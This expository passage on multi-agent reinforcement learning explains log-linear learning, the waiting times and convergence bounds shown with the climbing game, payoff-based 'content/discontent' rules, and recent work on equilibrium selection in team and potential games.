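In the long run, log-linear learners play the best joint action $a^*$ $e^{\beta(u(a^*) - u(a))}$ times as often as any other joint action $a$. As errors vanish, $\beta$ grows, and this ratio grows without limit whenever $u(a^*) > u(a)$, so the team spends nearly all its time at the highest common payoff. The proof needs a common payoff only because the number that determines each player's choice, the player's own payoff, must also determine the long-run shares. *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives the formula for all potential games, with the potential in place of $u$. In a Stag Hunt the potential can be highest at the worse equilibrium, and log-linear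 learners then spend most of their time there.

The accuracy that keeps a team at the best joint action also slows its escape from a worse one. For the climbing game the formula and a calculation of the average waiting time give:

| $\beta$ | Share of time at (a, a) | Average rounds to get from (b, b) to (a, a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | about 150 |
| 1 | 97% | about 3,300 |
| 2 | 99.96% | about 2.8 million |

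The losses of 30 barely matter here, because the team can avoid them by moving through joint actions with a payoff of 0. Without such a route, the wait is far longer. The three colleagues deciding whether to switch to a new procedure must pass through the −20 that they get when only two of them switch. With $\beta = 1$, they would spend almost 99 per cent of their time at the best equilibrium in the long run, but starting from the old procedure they would take about 230 billion rounds on average to reach it.

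Maddux and colleagues proved the first general upper limit on the time needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best payoff. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the number of rounds grows with $(N/\varepsilon)^{1/\max(\varepsilon, \Delta)}$, where $N$ is the number of joint actions and $\Delta$ is the gap between the best payoff and the next. For five players with four actions each, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a gap no larger than that, this factor alone exceeds $10^{40}$. The limit may be very loose, but they note that some exponential growth with the number of players is unavoidable without further assumptions, because finding the best joint action is NP-hard in general.

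### Rules that use only a player's own payoff

Log-linear learners must know what payoffs their other actions would have given. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) describes an older rule that doesn't require this. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each player is either "content" or "discontent". A discontent player acts at random. A content player repeats its last action, except for very rare experiments, and stays content if nothing has changed since the last round. In all other cases, a player becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-r}$, where $r$ is the payoff just received and $\varepsilon$ is small.

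With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a player becomes content 63 per cent of the time after a payoff of 0.9, but only 10 per cent of the time after a payoff of 0.5. Three players all become content together 25 per cent of the time at the higher payoff and 0.1 per cent of the time at the lower one. A team is therefore more likely to stay at a joint action with high payoffs. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the team spends almost all its time at joint actions with the highest total payoff, provided the players' actions affect one another's payoffs enough.

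Zhang and colleagues extend both rules to games with many steps. A critic estimates the long-run value of each joint action in each situation, and the players apply either rule to those values as if they were payoffs. In team games, log-linear learning then leads to the best joint policy as errors vanish.

*On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) shows that if all players but one follow a rule that maximises the total payoff, the remaining player can use a variant of it to steer everybody towards the outcome that player likes best. No rule based only on players' own payoffs both guarantees the highest total and gives nobody a reason to deviate. In team games such a deviation does no harm, because the outcome the deviating player likes best is also the best for the team.

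### Results in 2025 and 2026

The climbing game is 28 years old and still used as a test. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses it together with the penalty game and warns that naive exploration can easily end in a poor equilibrium. *QSIM* (2026), which proposes a way to stop Q-learning from overestimating values, reports that many algorithms fail to stabilise at the payoff of 11 or get stuck at safer equilibria. These remarks concern general-purpose methods; the specialised methods described above have solved the ordinary version, with two players and fixed payoffs.

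Other recent work changes the problem so that it has only one equilibrium, which removes the need to choose. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies a cooking game based on the video game *Overcooked*. Programs that compute a Nash equilibrium at each step may pick different equilibria at different steps, which disrupts their coordination. Programs that instead compute a risk-averse, slightly noisy equilibrium, which is unique, earned two to three times as much as the Nash programs they were paired with. The partners earned different amounts, so this was not strictly a team game, and the result does not show that the unique equilibrium is the best one.

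*Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) shows when simple best replies are enough to reach the highest potential. In one of its examples, the potential is highest, at 5, when both players choose 0, but if player 1 starts at 4, the players stop at the equilibrium (4, −4). When the collective benefit is differentiable, best replies lead to the unique equilibrium, which has the highest potential. Whether Radner's theorem applies depends on the same distinction between kinked and smooth payoffs.

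For larger teams, the obstacle is often finding the good joint action at all. Before a learner can assume that its partners will help, it needs some estimate of what their help is worth, which requires the team to have found the right combination of actions, or one close to it, by chance. Christianos and colleagues give the example of ten players on a 20-by-20 grid, which has about $10^{26}$ states and, with four moves per player, about a million joint actions in each state. They therefore tested their less computationally demanding method with seven and nine players only on tasks that reward partial success, which other algorithms could also solve.
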